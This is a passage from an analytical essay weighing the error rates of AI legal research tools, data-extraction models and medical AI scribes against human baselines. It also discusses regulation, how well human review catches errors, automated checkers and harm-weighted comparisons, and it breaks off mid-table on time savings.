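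The choice of products is another weakness. Vendors could withdraw before publication, which tends to remove bad results. LexisNexis withdrew from the February report, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that none of the market leaders were in the October report. In each study, at least one of the tested companies was a Vals AI customer.

The lawyers were a reasonable sample of ordinary practice, but not of the best human work. They could not ask follow-up questions and tended to answer briefly. A specialist who knew the client, or a lawyer who had seen the marking scheme, would probably have scored higher. The tools were also limited, because each had to answer from a single prompt and the research products date from July 2025. The two reports are therefore good evidence that lawyers leave out a lot under normal working conditions, but weaker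 evidence of how often lawyers or tools state something false.

### Fabricated citations in court

In 2023, a judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has since built a database of court decisions about material invented by AI. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, up from 712 in an earlier article, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Ochsner).

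The cases in the database range from invented decisions to false quotations from real ones. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) adds a third kind of error that courts find trickier, misstating what a real case decided. This is the kind that Magesh and colleagues found in the retrieval tools. The database probably undercounts it, because a judge can find out with one search that a case does not exist, but has to read a real case to see that a brief misdescribes it.

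The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, which is plausible, but lawyers may also have become more careful. The latest figures may rise as Charlotin finds more decisions.

The database shows that the failure happens often enough to take up judges' time. It does not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI. If that number doubled in a year while the number of recorded failures stayed the same, the error rate would have halved.

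Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* divides roughly 955 documented American cases of AI hallucination by 40 million cases filed since January 2023, and gets a rate of about one in 41,000, or 0.002 per cent. Clio sells software to law firms. Most of the 40 million cases probably involved no legal research by AI, and Clio warns that courts do not catch every false citation. If people used AI for research in 1 per cent of the cases and courts noticed one affected case in ten, the rate would be 9,550 in 400,000, or 2.4 per cent, a thousand times higher. Both assumptions are invented, but no better figures are available.

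The same problem affects comparisons between groups. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, which covers confirmed or suspected incidents, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) attributes 64 per cent to people representing themselves and 18 per cent to lawyers. He warns that these figures do not show which group makes more errors. That would require knowing how many filings each group made with AI. Neither collection includes bad citations that lawyers produce without AI, so they cannot show whether AI has made court filings less accurate overall.

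### How often people miscopy data

Medical researchers have measured human error in data extraction for decades. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled results from papers published between 1978 and 2008. They calculated error rates per field checked, such as a date of birth or a blood pressure.

| Method | What it involves | Errors per 100 fields (95% confidence interval) |
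|---|---|---|
| Record abstraction | Someone finds the facts in a patient's record and enters them in a study's form or database | 6.57 (5.51 to 7.72) |
| Optical scanning | Software reads a completed form | 0.74 (0.21 to 1.60) |
| Single data entry | One person types in a completed form | 0.29 (0.24 to 0.35) |
| Double data entry | Two people type in the same form independently, and a third settles differences | 0.14 (0.08 to 0.20) |

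Record abstraction had an error rate about 23 times that of single data entry. A typist only has to copy what is in each box of a form, whereas an abstractor has to search a long record and decide which of several entries is right. An AI scribe or summarising tool does the same kind of work as an abstractor, so typists' very low error rates are the wrong baseline for it.

Even the figure for abstraction is a rough guide. Individual results ranged from 0.7 to 27.8 per cent, and Garza and colleagues note that different counting rules alone can change a rate by a factor of two or more.

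Systematic reviews, which combine the results of all the studies on a question, also depend on people extracting data, in this case from published articles. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites a study that found an error rate of about 30 per cent for one person working alone. The study counted "any small discrepancy from the reference standard" as an error, so the figure includes many trivial differences. The rate was the same whatever the person's experience, but in the citing paper's own pilot, less experienced people made more errors.

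Research teams have long assumed that one person is not reliable enough to extract data alone. In *double extraction*, two people extract the data independently, compare their results and resolve any disagreement. The comparison misses an error if both people make it. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* notes that wrong or missing entries can survive the procedure and reach the final analysis.

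The data entry figures suggest how common shared errors are. If two typists each made mistakes in 0.29 per cent of fields, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong in the same field only 0.0008 per cent of the time:

0.0029 × 0.0029 = 0.0000084

The pooled rate after double entry was 0.14 per cent, more than 150 times as high. Part of the gap may be because the two rates come from different studies, or because the third person sometimes chose the wrong answer. But some fields are also harder than others. Two people who read the same illegible 1 as a 7 will agree, and so might two language models.

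### Models as a second extractor

Several research teams have tried replacing one of the two people with a model. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT and Elicit, a research tool, with human double extraction of 30 articles. Elicit had a precision of 92 per cent (the share of the extracted data that was correct) and a recall of 92 per cent (the share of the required data that it found). ChatGPT had a precision of 91 per cent and a recall of 89 per cent.

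*Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* reports 91 per cent agreement between the model and human extraction in one review and 89 per cent in another. Extraction by the model, with a person checking its work, took less than 14 minutes per study, 22 minutes less than extraction by people alone.

*Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a 2026 case study in health economics, reported a worse result. On average, AI-assisted extraction was accurate for 72.9 per cent of the data, while 13.4 per cent was incorrect, 5.3 per cent incomplete and 7.9 per cent missing. No study had all its data extracted correctly.

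A model cannot outscore people in a test that treats people's answers as correct. Suppose that a model agrees with the human data on 91 per cent of items and that the human data are wrong on 3 per cent. The model's true accuracy could be anywhere from 88 per cent, if it repeats every human error, to 94 per cent, if it is right on every item the humans got wrong. To find out whether a model could replace one of the two extractors, researchers would also have to score each person's first attempt against the final agreed answers, and check the article whenever the model disagreed with those answers.

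The 30 per cent error rate of single human extraction and the model's 8 or 9 per cent come from different articles and use different definitions of error, so comparing them would be no fairer than comparing GPT-4 with the PriMock57 doctors. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* reports that most evaluations have covered one model, few articles or a single run, and that some let models assess their own output.

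### A test with a newsroom's documents

Reporters also use language models to search collections of documents. For *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the proposed American ban on TikTok. In July and August 2025, they put five questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages from the user's documents. They repeated the questions with 10, 100 and 300 documents, but ChatGPT could not take 300.

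Twelve of the 40 answers (30 per cent) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 13 per cent for NotebookLM and 40 per cent for each of the other two tools. With so few answers, the difference between NotebookLM and the other two combined could be due to chance (p is about 0.15 on a standard test). One person marked all the answers, and no journalist answered the same questions.

The kind of error is more informative than the rate. The tools most often added unsupported remarks about a document's purpose or audience, or turned someone's opinion into a fact. They rarely invented names or numbers. One answer stated a senator's view of TikTok's dangers as fact. A legal tool makes the same attribution error when it presents a defendant's announcement as a court's view.

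### Features of tasks with fewer errors

The tools in the February 2025 report were most reliable when the document was short and the answer was in one place. All of them correctly copied an agreement's assignment clause, which was a single section with that title, but none found all three of the separate clauses on disclaimers of warranties. The lawyers also had trouble with scattered information. On a question that asked for 40 items from three credit agreements, they got 39.2 per cent right, compared with 61.7 per cent for the best tool.

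Where the answer appears matters more than length alone. One question about a deposition of Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes was how many lawyers represented her. Page 2 listed three, but a remark on page 14 showed that two others also represented her. Only one tool gave the right answer, and the human lawyers missed it. In the newsroom test, ChatGPT and Gemini made mistakes on the most specific question even when they had only ten documents.

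Models also seem to make fewer errors on answers, such as dates or names, that a reader can check against a single passage. In the newsroom test, facts of this kind were mostly right, but interpretations were not. Costs in the health economics study were an exception, with 25.4 per cent of the cost data incorrect. An article may report several costs, for different groups or years, and the model has to choose the right one.

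Telling a model that it may answer "not stated" should reduce invented answers, because the model then has an acceptable way to leave a field empty. There is little direct evidence for this. Asgari and colleagues gave GPT-4 this option in some prompts, but they changed other instructions in those prompts too. Some tests penalize models for declining to answer. Vincent AI scored lower because it refused to answer when its database lacked the necessary material, although Vals AI considered a refusal better than an invented answer.

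Allowing a model to decline questions does not guarantee that its remaining answers are sound, as the results for Ask Practical Law AI show. A useful experiment would ask the same model the same questions with and without the option to decline, including some questions that the source does not answer. It would count both the made-up answers and the correct answers that the option prevents.

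## Does human review catch the errors?

Courts hold whoever signs a brief responsible for its citations, and health services hold clinicians responsible for the notes they sign. Clinicians catch some of a model's errors, but probably miss many. In an experiment with 20 doctors, each of four serious errors in AI-drafted messages to patients was missed by at least 13 doctors. Yet British and Australian regulators exempt AI scribes that only document a consultation from the rules for medical devices, and leave clinicians to find the scribes' mistakes.

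### Which scribes count as medical devices

In Great Britain, the maker of a medical device must meet legal safety requirements, monitor the product in use and report serious incidents. A scribe's error rate does not decide whether it is a device. What matters is its intended purpose, meaning what the manufacturer's instructions, labels and advertising claim the product is for. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published on 29 July, gives nine examples. The table covers seven of them:

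| What the product does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises a consultation for the clinician to review | No |
| Drafts a discharge summary from the patient's record for review | No |
| Suggests billing or diagnosis codes for conditions that someone named aloud | No |
| Only summarises, but the maker claims that it "guides diagnosis" | Yes |
| Offers "insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
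| Saves its transcript without review and orders tests itself | Yes |

Two scribes that work identically can therefore have a different legal status because they are advertised differently. The Royal College of Physicians criticises this in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, arguing that even a plain summary influences decisions because the software selects what is important enough to include.

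The college also points out that suppliers previously had to register a scribe as a Class I device, the lowest-risk class, to join the health service's supplier list. Only devices in higher classes need certification by an outside body, so the old rule did not guarantee an independent test of accuracy. But it did legally require every listed maker to monitor its product.

The MHRA considers warnings the weakest way to reduce a risk and expects manufacturers to try safer design first. A manufacturer that only tells clinicians to check the draft is relying on a warning. However, the MHRA's guidance does not cover the safety of scribes that are not medical devices.

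NHS England partly fills this gap with its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, which tells buyers to ask suppliers for evidence of their products' error and omission rates. It also tells buyers to audit notes continually, and to collect and analyse their own monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. A separate clinical safety standard applies to suppliers whether or not their product is a medical device.

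Suppliers certify themselves for the national list, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. Each buyer has to define its own measures of accuracy, so the error rates two suppliers report could be as hard to compare as those in the published studies.

Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) also exempts scribes that only document, but its exemption is narrower for software that summarises a patient's record. Its example of an exempt product drafts a discharge summary without deciding what in the record is relevant. It is hard to see how software could summarise a long record without making that decision.

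The TGA reviewed the 12 AI scribes most widely used in Australia and found that eight had functions beyond documentation that probably make them medical devices, according to Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026). Two were unlikely to be devices, and the agency needed more information about the other two. A TGA official says in The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) that the review also found a lack of monitoring controls, and that the agency is moving to enforcement against unapproved devices.

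The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, but AI scribes generally do not count as devices, according to *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, 2026). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, treats the oversight of scribes as unsettled and asks in *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* what information health care providers and policymakers need to minimise the tools' mistakes.

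### What doctors missed in drafted messages

The experiment with 20 doctors comes from a second 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, on messages that patients send through a hospital's website. Primary-care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to such messages and edited them as they saw fit. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, four of the drafts contained a serious error:

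- a misspelt drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot
- a failure to recognise diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, in a child whose symptoms the draft attributed to a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed about two thirds of these errors on average. Only five noticed the problem in the child's case, and only one corrected all four drafts. Afterwards, 90 per cent said they trusted the drafts and 75 per cent considered them safe to use.

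Between seven and nine doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four per draft must have edited the text but left the error in. An edit is therefore poor evidence that someone has checked the whole draft.

The sample was small, so the estimates are imprecise. If 13 of 20 doctors miss an error, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share runs from 43 to 82 per cent. The published results also include no comparison with doctors who answered the same messages without a draft. Some doctors might have overlooked the ketoacidosis anyway, so the study can't show how much harm the drafts do, although it does measure how well doctors correct them.

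Checking a scribe's note also differs from checking these messages. Most of the errors in the messages required medical knowledge to spot, and the patients were fictitious. A clinician who has just prescribed a drug should find it easier to notice a wrong dose in the note. But the clinician may have to rely on memory of the conversation, whereas a doctor answering a message can reread it.

In real use, health workers are more selective about drafted replies. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 professionals at a New York health system used 19.4 per cent of the drafts between October 2023 and August 2024. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live trials used few drafts and nearly always had to edit those they sent.

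The simulation may therefore overstate how many faulty messages would reach patients. But people can reject a draft because it is too long or has the wrong tone, and they might keep a concise, friendly one that contains a medical error.

In a study of dictated notes from real records by Zhou and colleagues, the physicians' final review roughly halved the number of notes with a clinically significant transcription error, from 32 to 17. A professional transcriptionist had probably already removed the easiest errors, but the physicians had the advantage of checking their own words.

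### What editing records reveal about checking

A scribe's software can record every change a clinician makes to a draft, which provides data on far more notes than any experiment. Sanmark's study used these records from April 2024 to October 2025 at Capio Ramsay Santé, a Swedish health care provider. Some of its authors worked for Tandem Health, which makes the scribe, but the person who did the statistical analysis had no ties to the company.

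The 236,153 notes in the study's title are only those that clinicians edited. The scribe had generated 376,596 notes, but the researchers excluded 138,196 (37 per cent) with no recorded editing time and another 2,247 with editing times above three hours. Elsewhere the paper gives the unedited share as about 42 per cent, which does not match these counts.

It would be easy to read the 37 per cent as the share of drafts that needed no correction, or as the share that nobody checked. Neither reading is justified. Conversations with users suggested that an unedited draft could have had three different fates:

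| What the clinician did | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| Put the draft into the patient's record unchanged | The draft was accurate, or the clinician missed or ignored its errors |
| Moved the draft into the record and corrected it there | The clinician checked it, but the scribe's software did not record the changes |
| Discarded the draft and wrote a new note | The draft was not useful |

The scribe's software tracked which drafts clinicians transferred to the record, but the researchers did not obtain this information for individual notes. Even with it, they could not have distinguished clinicians who read every line and found nothing wrong from those who signed without reading, since neither group would have made any edits.

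Editing time is almost as ambiguous. The median was 93 seconds per edited note, measured from the first change to the last. This leaves out any reading before the first change and includes interruptions between changes. The researchers also could not tell whether a clinician had corrected a dose or improved the style. A note with a single recorded change may have counted as unedited, because its measured editing time would be zero.

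Clinicians spent a median of 84.0 seconds on a draft in their first two months with the scribe and 84.5 seconds afterwards, and the share of drafts they left unedited hardly changed. (Both medians are below the overall 93 seconds, so they must have been calculated differently.) If clinicians had become careless as they got used to the scribe, they would probably have edited fewer drafts and spent less time on them. This is only weak evidence against growing carelessness, because people can keep polishing the style of a note while paying less attention to its facts.

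Clinicians spent about 55 per cent less time editing notes of telephone consultations than notes of in-person visits. This could mean that they missed errors, such as invented physical examinations, which two of the three scribes that Fox and colleagues tested added to notes of telephone calls. It could also mean that the telephone notes were shorter. It is unclear which, because the editing records do not include the errors that clinicians should have corrected.

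Tandem's scribe also makes users wait for a set review period before they can transfer a note, and managers can monitor how often clinicians edit. The delay gives clinicians time to read the draft but doesn't ensure that they do. If managers treated a low editing rate as a sign of neglect, clinicians could raise their rate by making trivial changes.

### Why errors survive a reading

Language models usually write their mistakes as fluently as everything else, which makes them harder to notice than garbled text. In TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, the physician Rebecca Andrews describes a patient who said she could try to eat more meat for protein. The scribe recorded her as a vegetarian. The entry looks plausible and harmless, so a reader has no reason to question it unless they remember what the patient said.

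Omissions are even harder to notice, because everything left in the note may be correct. Stanciuc reports that one summary left out a consultant's instruction to give the patient a repeat prescription for migraine medication. According to Healthwatch, patients are often the ones who notice such errors, although many never see their notes and may not know what should be in them.

Physicians also forget details of the visit over time, and those in the California pilot typically rated their drafts hours later. Reading the draft before recalling the visit may make their memory less accurate, because a confidently worded account can influence what they remember.

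The Swedish scribe does not keep the audio, which protects patients' privacy but means the clinician cannot listen again to a disputed passage. NHS England suggests that buyers ask whether users can see the transcript and how long the supplier keeps the audio. A transcript can help the clinician find something the scribe has invented, but not a drug name that the speech recognition has misheard.

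**Doctors can check less carefully when drafts are usually right.** *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Biro and colleagues suggest that it contributed to their results, because most of the 18 drafts were sound and the doctors may have become less vigilant as they read. Better scribes could strengthen this effect, since careful reading can seem like wasted effort after days of finding no errors. At the error rate that Fox and colleagues found, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would meet about six faulty drafts a day, but if 1 per cent of drafts were faulty, the doctor would meet only one a week.

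The experiment did not vary how many drafts contained errors, so it cannot confirm this explanation. Other causes are plausible, such as tiredness or difficulty thinking of another diagnosis once the draft has suggested one.

**Checking takes time that the scribe is supposed to save.** Clinicians in Sanmark's survey estimated that the scribe had cut their documentation time from 6.7 to 4.7 minutes per note. This saving is uncertain because only 177 clinicians answered, all regular users, and they relied on memory. Andrews believes the expectation of greater efficiency may increase clinicians' workload and leave them less protected time for review.

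In *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to health service managers, NHS England lists capacity for additional appointments among the benefits of scribes. It also asks boards to consider automation bias and to ensure that users review every output. These two aims conflict if a hospital fills all the saved time with appointments.

### Can another model check the note?

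A second language model doesn't get tired and can compare every sentence with the transcript in seconds. The results look promising for content that is present in the text. Fox and colleagues cite a test by Chung and colleagues (2026) on AI-written summaries of hospital stays. The best version of the checker had access to the patient's record and agreed with clinicians on 93.2 per cent of the statements.

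A checker can have a high agreement rate and still miss the errors. Suppose a summary contains 60 statements and five are unsupported. A checker that approved all 60 would miss all five errors but still agree with a perfect reviewer on 55 statements, or 92 per cent. A buyer should therefore ask what share of the unsupported statements the checker caught and how many supported statements it flagged.

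Models are much worse at noticing what a note leaves out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the companion paper to the audit by Fox and colleagues, tested models on notes that each lacked one known fact. The models were poor at detecting the missing facts but good at spotting content that someone had added or altered.

To find omissions, a model, like a human reviewer, must first decide which facts belong in the note. Instructing the model to list the facts first improved its results only somewhat. The list also has to be correct, and even the two clinicians who listed facts from the same PriMock57 consultations disagreed about which were relevant.

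Automated checkers can also confuse different kinds of error. Fox and colleagues describe a trial supervised by the MHRA in which a model judged artificial radiology reports. The model treated missing findings as unsupported statements, whereas radiologists distinguished between the two. They also cite an evaluation in which a scribe company attributed much of the incompleteness its checker had reported to the checker's overly strict rules.

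A stricter checker gives doctors fewer warnings but can miss important errors. In the sample of 115 notes, the strict review accepted 1.17 errors per note and the lenient one 8.90. At those rates, a doctor with 20 patients a day would get about 23 warnings a day from a strict checker and 178 from a lenient one. Some of these would be duplicates, but few doctors would read 178 warnings carefully. Reading 23 would be manageable, but the strict review had rejected all 13 of the important errors that clinicians later judged to be real.

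An automated checker that compares a note only with the transcript can't detect speech recognition errors. If the transcript contains the wrong drug, a note that repeats it will pass. The checker also has no record of what the clinician saw or did without speaking. The clinician's memory is most useful for catching these errors, so an automated check could complement human review. But clinicians may read a note less carefully if they see that it has passed the check, which would cancel some of the benefit.

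### Who is responsible for a signed note

Clinicians remain responsible for the record, however it was drafted. NHS England requires users to review, validate and approve anything an AI scribe generates before anyone relies on it for a patient's care. The TGA makes health professionals responsible for verifying the accuracy of what enters the record. Reddy and colleagues found that 11 AI scribes wrote worse notes than people. The Hospitalist quotes them as saying that a scribe's output is a draft that requires review and editing.

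The clinician's employer can be liable too. According to NHS England, a hospital trust or general practice owes its patients a duty of care that it cannot pass to a supplier. If no other party is clearly liable for a harmful error, or the supplier lacks sufficient cover, the trust may face the claim. It can still sue the supplier, so its contract with them matters. NHS England warns that courts have decided few such cases.

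The Royal College of Physicians expects the MHRA's decision to shift more responsibility to clinicians and trusts. Andrews wants clinicians and suppliers to share it. A practical argument for sharing it is that a clinician can correct one note, but only the supplier can change the prompt or template that causes the same omission in thousands of others, and the supplier first has to learn of the error.

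Clinicians can be responsible for a note and still lack the means to find every mistake in it. It is reasonable to expect a doctor to notice a drug they did not prescribe, but less reasonable to expect them to remember every symptom that ten patients mentioned that morning. The employer decides how many patients the doctor sees and whether the day includes time for review. NHS England therefore asks boards to provide training and clear ways to report incidents, and to negotiate contracts that let them audit the supplier, including when it updates the AI model. An update can change which errors a scribe makes, so clinicians who have learned to check for the earlier errors may miss new ones.

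## What does prudent reliance require?

How much to rely on a language model depends on how well it has been shown to do the particular task, how much harm a mistake could do and how easily someone can catch the mistake. A lawyer can quickly look up whether a cited case exists, so even a model that sometimes invents cases can be safe to use if the lawyer always checks. A clinician can't check as quickly for a symptom missing from a note, so the draft itself has to be better.

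### Which standard should an AI system meet?

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, argues that AI needn't be perfect, only better than a system that already fails patients, according to KFF's *The Business of Health with Chip Kahn*. In a talk described in Computer History Museum's *A Giant Leap*, Wachter listed burnout, long waits and preventable errors among those failures. The physician Joshua Liu argues that AI should be at least as safe as the average clinician, and compares it to self-driving cars, whose accident rates mean little unless compared with those of human drivers. If notes written with an AI scribe do less harm than clinicians' own notes, a clinic that refuses to use one accepts avoidable harm.

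Whether a system is accurate enough depends on which human it is compared with. In *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) use the best clinician who is reasonably available, often the person the system would replace. Treloar and colleagues filmed interns whose accuracy varied so widely that an AI scribe could be more accurate than the average intern and still much less accurate than the best one.

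Mainz and colleagues argue that it can be right to use a system that is less accurate than people if it is cheaper or faster. In their example, clinicians diagnose 90 of 100 patients correctly, but 15 die of sepsis, ten of them because a correct diagnosis came too late. A faster system diagnoses only 80 correctly and misses ten cases, but everyone it identifies survives, so fewer people die. Speed rarely matters this much for a clinical note, so only the argument from cost applies to scribes. That argument holds only if the savings do more good elsewhere than the lost accuracy does harm. On some ethical views, many small benefits cannot make up for a few deaths.

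Others would demand more of machines than of people. Günther and Kasirzadeh, whom Mainz and colleagues cite, defend a stricter standard for transparency. The legal scholar Amelie Berz argues that doctors have a duty to rely on a statistically better AI system only if their institution has endorsed it and they know enough about it to judge when it applies. Researchers at Flinders University want AI held to standards comparable to those for health professionals, according to ICT&health's *Medical AI races ahead of safety, experts warn*. Those standards could include supervision as well as a similar error rate.

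*Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) calls for independent evaluation of an AI scribe's accuracy, completeness and time savings before its widespread use. Healthcare Dive reports that Reddy and colleagues, who found that 11 AI scribes wrote worse notes than people, also call for "independent, vendor-neutral evaluations" before large-scale deployment.

Ontario's approval of AI scribes supports this position. The province's purchasing agency approved 20 scribes, but the accuracy of the notes counted for only 4 per cent of a product's score, while a presence in Ontario could count for up to 30 per cent, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*. The province's Auditor General found that more than half of the scribes gave incorrect medical information, 45 per cent hallucinated and 30 per cent left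 information out (C.D. Howe Institute, 2026). These appear to be shares of the 20 products, so they don't show how many notes contain errors. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, doctors who use scribes argue that the agency's reliance on suppliers' unverified reports was a more important finding than the hallucinations.

The consultant Will Falk replied that the auditor had tested old products and that every serious deployment assumes clinicians will review the notes (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). That the products were old is a good reason to test the new ones, and review is a safeguard only to the extent that it catches errors. The auditor recommended better purchasing rather than less use.

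Waiting also has drawbacks, because the notes clinicians write themselves are often poor. Topaz and colleagues cite a study of home nursing in which about half of the problems that nurses and patients discussed were never recorded, although some were minor or outside the nurses' role. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro write in *AI Scribes* that burnout and mental overload also cause errors, which scribes may reduce. *Is AI in Hospitals Really Helping Patients?* (Isenegger, 2026) describes a study by Olson and colleagues in which the share of 263 clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 per cent after 30 days with a scribe. A before-and-after comparison can't show how much of this fall was due to the scribe, and a month is too short to show whether the improvement lasts.

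How much a clinic loses by delaying depends on what evidence it waits for. Fox and colleagues generated most of their notes in three days and spent about $530 on model calls to review all 565. A clinic could therefore test a scribe in a few weeks, perhaps during a small pilot, and lose little by waiting. A trial that followed patients' health for years would delay any benefit much longer, and the product it tested would be outdated by the time the results came out.

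### Do AI errors justify a stricter standard?

One argument for a stricter standard is that a fault in an AI scribe affects every clinic that uses it, while a doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients. Topaz and colleagues mention a health system where more than 7,000 physicians used AI scribes in over 2.5 million encounters in 14 months. An error in one note per thousand would have affected about 2,500 encounters.

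If the physicians had made different errors at the same rate, the total would have been the same. Repetition therefore doesn't raise the average harm, but it makes sudden changes more likely. A bad update could introduce an error everywhere at once, although the supplier could also correct it everywhere once someone noticed. Asgari and colleagues use a harm scale that accounts for repetition by rating an injury one level higher if it affects several patients. For example, one death is "major" and several are "catastrophic".

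Repeated errors can also affect the same groups of patients. Topaz and colleagues cite research, including their own, in which speech recognition was less accurate for Black patients than for white patients. A scribe could improve the average note while making some patients' notes worse. This is a strong reason to measure error rates separately for each group and to require more of a scribe than a good average.

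Sorin and Klang (2026) warn in *AI Scribe Safety* that errors spread after a clinician signs the note. A wrong dose can enter the next medication list, and billing codes, referrals and other AI tools may draw on the faulty note. This spread makes errors more harmful, but errors in notes written by people spread the same way, so it does not by itself justify a stricter standard for AI scribes.

AI errors may also be harder to notice than human ones, but a comparison of signed notes already includes every error that reviewers missed. Requiring a lower error rate from AI for this reason would count the same problem twice.

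Another argument is that responsibility is unclear. Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that the Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello asked Wachter whether it is fair to blame a physician who has learned to trust a system that was right the last 20 times. A more accurate scribe would make errors rarer but wouldn't settle who should pay for them. Contracts and liability law can settle that, and they also affect safety, because a supplier that bears none of the cost of an error has less reason to fix it.

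Clinicians who delegate a note may also lose some of the thinking involved in writing it. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro point out in *AI Scribes* that clinicians decide what matters and test their ideas about the diagnosis as they write. This loss could occur even if every note the AI scribe wrote were perfect, and an audit of the notes would not reveal it.

The evidence for such a loss is thin. The editorial cites a project in which experts judged that about one in six AI-drafted pre-anaesthesia assessments negatively affected clinical decisions, but bad content in the drafts could explain this. In *Is AI the Cure for Health Care's Biggest Challenges?*, Wachter tells Ford about gastroenterologists who became worse at finding precancerous growths on their own after three months with an AI tool. Spotting a growth on a screen, though, is a very different skill from reasoning about a patient's history.

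Typing during a visit also takes attention away from the patient. The geriatrician Nihal Haque told JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, that a scribe made it possible to look up from the laptop and make eye contact. A reasonable compromise might be for the scribe to draft the history and the clinician to write the assessment, especially if the clinician is still in training. No study cited here has tested this arrangement.

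### How much harm remains after review?

A simple model combines how often errors occur, how many get past the reviewer and how much harm they could do:

remaining harm = the sum, over all types of error, of frequency × chance of escaping review × severity

Frequency is the number of errors of that type per draft, and severity is a weight for the likely harm. The formula assumes that review only removes errors, but a tired clinician can also add them.

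Severity matters because a wrong appointment date and a wrong dose each add one error to a plain count. Frequency matters too. Asgari and colleagues found 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations, so the average major hallucination would have to do about 3.4 times as much harm as the average major omission for the two types to do equal harm overall.

Review can change this ratio. If clinicians caught half of the major hallucinations but only a fifth of the major omissions, because missing text is harder to notice, about 42 hallucinations and 229 omissions would remain. A hallucination would then have to be about 5.5 times as harmful as an omission for the two types to do equal total harm. A clinic that looked only at severity could spend most of its effort on the type that does less total harm.

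Harm scales such as the one Taylor and colleagues used only rank errors, so choosing the weights requires judgement. Repeating the calculation with several weights is therefore sensible.

All numbers in the following example are invented. They reflect Liu's suggestion that AI scribes may invent more details than people do but leave fewer out, which not every study supports. An unsupported statement counts as three points of harm and an omission as one.

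| Per 100 notes | Clinician's own finished notes | AI drafts before review |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statements | 10 | 30 |
| Omissions | 40 | 15 |
| All errors | 50 | 45 |
| Points of harm | 70 | 105 |

The AI drafts contain 10 per cent fewer errors but 50 per cent more potential harm. A clinician who catches a fifth of each type leaves 84 points, which is still worse than the clinician's own notes. If the clinician catches half, only 52.5 points remain. The break-even detection rate is the share of errors a reviewer must catch for both kinds of note to leave the same harm:

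1 − (harm in the clinician's own notes ÷ harm in the AI drafts) = 1 − 70 ÷ 105 = 33 per cent

This rate depends strongly on the severity weight. If an unsupported statement were only as harmful as an omission, the drafts would be better even without review. If it were five times as harmful, the clinician would have to catch 45 per cent of errors. The rate also depends on which types of error the clinician catches. With the original weights, a clinician who noticed only a tenth of the omissions would have to catch 37 per cent of the unsupported statements.

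The two studies that counted errors in hospital summaries allow the same calculation with real data. In San Francisco, physicians made 1.82 errors per summary and GPT-4 Turbo made 2.91, so a reviewer would have to catch 37 per cent of the model's errors to match the physicians' rate. In Shiyan, the figure is 40 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 46 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. Counting every error equally is reasonable here, because the average error had almost the same potential for harm whether a physician or a model made it.

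In the experiment with AI-drafted messages to patients, doctors caught about a third of the serious errors. That rate would be slightly too low in both hospitals, though it is only a rough guide because checking a message differs from checking a hospital summary. Most of the models' extra errors were omissions, so catching even 40 per cent could be difficult.

The 31.3 per cent rate for commercial scribes can't be used this way, because Fox and colleagues didn't measure errors in clinicians' own notes or how many errors a reviewing clinician would catch.

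### Is the time saved worth the risk?

Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues published *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* in the medical journal JAMA in April 2026. The study followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems that introduced scribes between June 2023 and August 2025. It compared changes among the 1,809 who got access to a scribe with changes among those who did not. The times in the table are per eight hours of scheduled patient care.

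| Outcome | All clinicians with access | Those who used it in at least half of visits |
|---|---|---|
| Total time in the record system | 13.4 minutes less | 21.3 minutes less |
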